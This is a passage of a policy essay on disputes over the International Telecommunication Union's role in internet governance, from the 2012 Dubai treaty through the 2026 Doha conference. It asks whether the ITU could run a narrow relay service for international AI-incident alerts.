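Opponents answered that human rights belong to individuals, not to states. Iran called for a vote, and the addition passed 77 to 33, with 8 abstentions. The United States then announced that it could not sign the treaty.

Of the 144 states entitled to sign the treaty, 89 signed in Dubai and 55 did not. eWeek's *WCIT Treaty Talks End in Dubai With Walkout of U.S., Allies* reports that the United States and 55 others did not sign, which seems to count the United States twice. The signatories included China, Indonesia, Malaysia and Singapore, according to Fierce Wireless' *Fear and loathing at the WCIT*. The European Union's members, Japan and Australia refused, as did Kenya, Costa Rica and Colombia. Touré pointed out that the signatories represented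 most of the world's people and the great majority of those without an internet connection.

The 2012 treaty has applied among its signatories since January 2015, but according to the ITU, the 1988 treaty still governs their relations with everyone else.

The feared takeover did not happen. The resolution gave the ITU no new power, and multistakeholder bodies still manage the internet's names and addresses. But in Next TV's *ITU Internet Resolution Draws Fire*, Rey Ramsey of TechNet, an American technology lobby group, warned that a Secretary-General might later treat a non-binding resolution as binding. A proposal for AI alerts would raise the same worry, however mild its wording.

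### New IP and facial recognition

In 2019 the Chinese company Huawei, with China's state telecom operators and industry ministry, proposed that the ITU develop a new set of internet protocols called New IP. Huawei argued that the existing protocols could not guarantee fast enough delivery for uses such as remote surgery, and were too easy to attack. Western governments and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the open group of engineers that maintains the existing protocols, replied that engineers could extend them without replacing them. The ITU did not adopt New IP.

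The proposed network's ability to cut off traffic to or from a given address attracted particular suspicion. Huawei's engineers presented this as a defence against attacks that flood a server with traffic, but a government could also use it to block a newspaper's website.

AI alerts raise the same problem. A useful warning about hostile AI agents may include a list of internet addresses to block. If the ITU sent such lists to every member, its critics would ask who checked that each address belonged to an attacker. An alert service could avoid most of this argument by leaving the lists to national response teams, which already exchange them.

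Chinese companies also became very active in the ITU's work on surveillance technology. The *Financial Times* reported in December 2019 that ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom were among those proposing standards for facial recognition and video monitoring. Critics objected that some drafts went beyond technical matters and described uses such as police watching people in public places. ITU standards are voluntary, but poorer countries often adopt them as national policy, which helps companies whose products already comply.

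Chinese influence at the ITU grew partly because Western companies sent fewer engineers to ITU meetings than they could have, mostly preferring to write standards elsewhere, including at the IETF. Something similar could happen with AI alerts. If American and European experts stayed away while a study group drafted the severity scale, they might later reject it as a Chinese document.

Members still disagree over this work. At the 2024 standards assembly they took a rare vote on who should lead study groups, according to the DNS Research Federation, a non-profit that studies internet policy. When they could not agree on a new resolution, they often turned the proposal into an "action line", which carries less weight.

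### The 2022 election

The 2022 election for Secretary-General drew more public attention than any ITU standard. Houlin Zhao of China was leaving after eight years in the post. The United States nominated Doreen Bogdan-Martin, who ran the ITU's development bureau. Russia nominated Rashid Ismailov, a former deputy communications minister who had also worked for Huawei.

In a joint statement that February, Russia and China had called for equal rights to govern the internet and a larger role for the ITU in governing it. Supporters of Bogdan-Martin therefore presented the election as a choice between an open internet and one under state control. She won by 139 votes to 25.

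Russia had invaded Ukraine seven months earlier, so it is hard to tell how many of those votes were about the internet. Russia also lost its seat on the ITU Council for the first time in 75 years (Antipov, 2026, *Впервые за 75 лет остались за бортом*). Its candidate for the Radio Regulations Board received 57 votes, while its 2018 candidate had won with 121.

### The case for a larger ITU role

Russia and China argue that countries should have an equal say in rules that affect all of them. The ITU gives each state one vote, whereas a country without a technology industry has little influence in a forum led by engineers and companies, such as the IETF. Anyone may join the IETF for free, but a government with three telecommunications experts cannot spare one to follow its discussions. The ITU Constitution also recognises each state's sovereign right to regulate its telecommunications. Iran's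 Foreign Ministry has cited this provision in a document complaining of unauthorised services from neighbouring countries.

They also object to relying on a few foreign companies. A government that depends on American cloud services may lose them if the United States imposes sanctions. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former US intelligence contractor, disclosed that the American government was collecting data through US technology companies, which made the concern more common among US allies too.

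Russian diplomats now apply the argument to AI. In CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026), Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy UN representative, spoke of states that want to build their digital future without "diktat" from certain countries and corporations. China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, accused some major powers of trying to preserve their technological superiority through monopoly.

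The argument for a rule requiring earlier notice is stronger than its best-known advocates make it look. A government like Australia's, which was notified late about the Medicare files, could want such a rule without supporting censorship.

An equal say for governments does little for people whose own government blocks the internet. Russia and China block it extensively, and Iran has cut off its whole population. Developing countries are also less united than the signatures on the ITU's 2012 treaty suggest, since several refused to sign. Many that did sign wanted lower roaming charges or a stronger position in negotiations with foreign operators, and had no particular interest in controlling websites.

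### Resolution 146 at PP-26

The 2012 split left open whether members would revise the ITRs again. Resolution 146 of the Plenipotentiary Conference provides for regular reviews, but the series of expert groups that carried them out has not agreed on what should follow. The latest group considered AI rules among other subjects.

At the ITU's 2026 Plenipotentiary Conference (PP-26) in Doha, some proposals would have reopened negotiations on the International Telecommunication Regulations (ITRs), while others would have ended reviews of the treaty. CircleID's *ITU Meeting in Doha to Consider Proposals Affecting Global Internet Governance* reported that a group of African countries submitted an amendment to Resolution 146 on 7 November, two days before the conference opened. EU governments had agreed in June to oppose both a new World Conference on International Telecommunications (WCIT) and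 a thorough revision of the ITRs, according to the Council of the EU's *Konferencja pełnomocników Międzynarodowego Związku Telekomunikacyjnego 2026* (2026).

The outcome is still not public. The conference's decisions had broad support. About 88% of the states present signed its Final Acts, according to CircleID, compared with 62% of those entitled to sign in 2012. The comparison proves little, because signing a plenipotentiary's Final Acts is more routine than accepting new ITRs. But a decision to call a new WCIT over European and American objections would probably have caused a public row by now.

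### The elections in Doha

Bogdan-Martin's vote rose from 139 in 2022 to 164, but this time she ran unopposed, according to Telecompaper's *ITU member states return Bogdan-Martin for second term unopposed*. Japan, France and Estonia won the three sector director posts.

Russia failed to regain a seat on the ITU Council. It received 72 votes, and the five seats for Eastern Europe and Northern Asia went to Azerbaijan, Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Poland and Romania, according to EconoTimes' *Russia Fails to Win ITU Council and Radio Regulations Board Seats* (2026). Its candidate for the Radio Regulations Board, Nikolay Varlamov, also lost. In his second attempt, he got 58 votes, one more than in 2022, while Azerbaijan's candidate got 111 and Kazakhstan's 70.

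Russia's war in Ukraine was one reason it lost a leadership vote at the ITU. Ukraine's ambassador in Geneva said Russia would stay isolated until it stopped its aggression, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Loses UN Telecoms Agency Leadership Vote* (2026). But one UN diplomat said Russia's chances were improving because some countries wanted normal trade and security relations again. Before the vote, an association of Russian telecommunications companies complained to President Putin that the digital ministry had only one or two people working on international affairs, which the ministry disputed.

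The United States and China both won seats on the Council and the Radio Regulations Board. Business News This Week's *ITU elects members of ITU Council and Radio Regulations Board* (2026) lists 13 African countries on the new Council, including Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa. Any proposal for an AI alert service before 2030 would have to get through a Council that includes both the United States and China, and could not pass without support from some of the developing countries.

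### Have the internet disputes faded?

Alexander, the former US official, thinks open battles over internet governance are fading. She traces the change to 2016, when the US government gave up its oversight of ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet names and addresses. She managed that process. Critics could no longer say that Washington controlled the internet, and ICANN has since joined the ITU's development sector. She also counts it as a victory that democracies lead the ITU, although the deputy Secretary-General comes from Bahrain, a monarchy.

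The Internet Society was more worried in August, warning that PP-26 could still expand the ITU's authority over internet standards and network architecture. It opposed giving an ITU working group on internet policy a larger role because only governments make decisions there. It also opposed forcing large internet companies to pay for the delivery of their traffic, a proposal similar to one European operators had made before Dubai. It accepted ITU studies of AI that stay within the organisation's technical field and do not repeat work under way elsewhere.

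Alexander is right about the elections, but choosing who runs the ITU doesn't settle the limits of its work. An American Secretary-General still has to carry out resolutions she dislikes. Governments were reopening the 2012 argument in the month of her re-election, through their proposals on Resolution 146. The dispute has become quieter and more technical, so it is less likely to wreck a conference, which is a modest improvement for an alert service.

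### Opposition to a UN role in AI

Some governments that are comfortable with the ITU object to any UN authority over AI, most clearly the United States. It sponsored the ITU's Secretary-General and won seats on its governing bodies, but President Trump told the General Assembly in September 2026 that he rejected any "globalist scheme" for regulating AI, according to El Cronista. At the Security Council that month, the American representative opposed global governance of AI and shifting responsibility onto international organisations, while China asked for limits and close cooperation.

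Washington wants to decide for itself how to control American companies, so its objection goes beyond the ITU's mandate and would remain if another UN agency hosted the alert service. The objection does not rule out exchanging warnings, since the United States agreed with China on a channel for AI incidents in the same month. American companies are less opposed than their government. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic told the Security Council that no state or company could manage the risks alone, and supported international safeguards.

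European governments support the UN's scientific panel and its dialogue on AI governance, but want the ITU to keep to its own field. Their common position for Doha supported the ITU's AI work "within its mandate", mentioning the AI for Good summits, and asked it not to duplicate other bodies. It also insisted on zero nominal growth in the contributory unit, which is used to calculate members' payments, so even a European government that liked the idea of an alert desk might refuse to pay for it.

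A vote in November 2026 shows how hard it can be to separate these objections. A General Assembly committee voted 79 to 57 to approve a resolution on AI and development that Russia had drafted with Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua. The text affirms the UN's role in discussing non-military AI and warns against a monopoly by a few companies and states. *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (EconoTimes, 2026), which cites the UN's press release, reports 47 abstentions. CNews reports 42, probably from an early count. The General Assembly is due to consider the text in December.

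The 57 governments did not all reject a UN role. The United States said the draft favoured particular technologies. The EU thought it would prejudge a separate UN process on digital policy, and Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural. Of the governments that did not vote against the draft, Mexico supported it but asked members to respect the existing mandates of the panel and the dialogue, and Zambia abstained because poorer countries had no secure funding to attend the next dialogue.

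The 79 votes in favour were fewer than half of the 183 cast, counting abstentions. That many votes could pass an ITU resolution on alerts, but the countries with most of the leading AI companies would vote against it or, at best, ignore it. If Russia sponsored the resolution, several European governments would vote against almost any text, because the EU's position for Doha also commits its members to a common line on Russia in international bodies.

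### Would a narrow relay meet less resistance?

Each kind of opposition applies to a different part of an alert service. Governments that distrust the ITU would object most to a severity scale written in its study groups, to rules about online content, and to ITU officials judging a company's model. The United States would object most to a duty to report. A service that only forwarded signed warnings from one government to the others would avoid nearly all of these objections.

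Some signs suggest that governments would accept the ITU as a relay. Members reached the Doha decision on emergency systems "for all hazards" by consensus, according to IT-Online. The EU wants the ITU to do more to help states prevent, detect and stop interference with satellite navigation. European governments will evidently expand the ITU's work when the task is technical and the people in danger are pilots and ships' crews. For Washington, a relay would leave every judgement about an American company to governments, including its own.

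But opponents rejected a modest text in 2012 because they expected a larger one to follow. They can also point out that the ITU has expanded its work from telecommunications into information technology since 1998 without changing the purposes in its Constitution. A relay proposal would therefore need limits that a later Secretary-General could not easily loosen. Members could exclude warnings about what people say or publish, forbid the ITU to add its own assessment, and end the service in 2030 unless the next Plenipotentiary Conference renews it. Excluding warnings about content would also help prevent a government from using the relay to report a foreign chatbot for criticising its leaders.

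The choice of sponsor would matter nearly as much, and Kenya would be a good one. It sits on the new Council, declined to sign the ITRs in Dubai, belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes, and has a national response team that the ITU set up. A Kenyan proposal would be hard to dismiss as a Russian or Chinese plan.

The same limits would make the service less attractive to the governments that most want one. Mexico, Cuba and others have asked for influence over how the world manages AI, but a relay would give them only the warnings that other governments chose to send. Some might refuse to support it if they saw it as a substitute for that influence. Members could offer them a say in the operating rules, such as how quickly the ITU must forward a message, but the United States would probably resist if those rules began to cover what a government must report.
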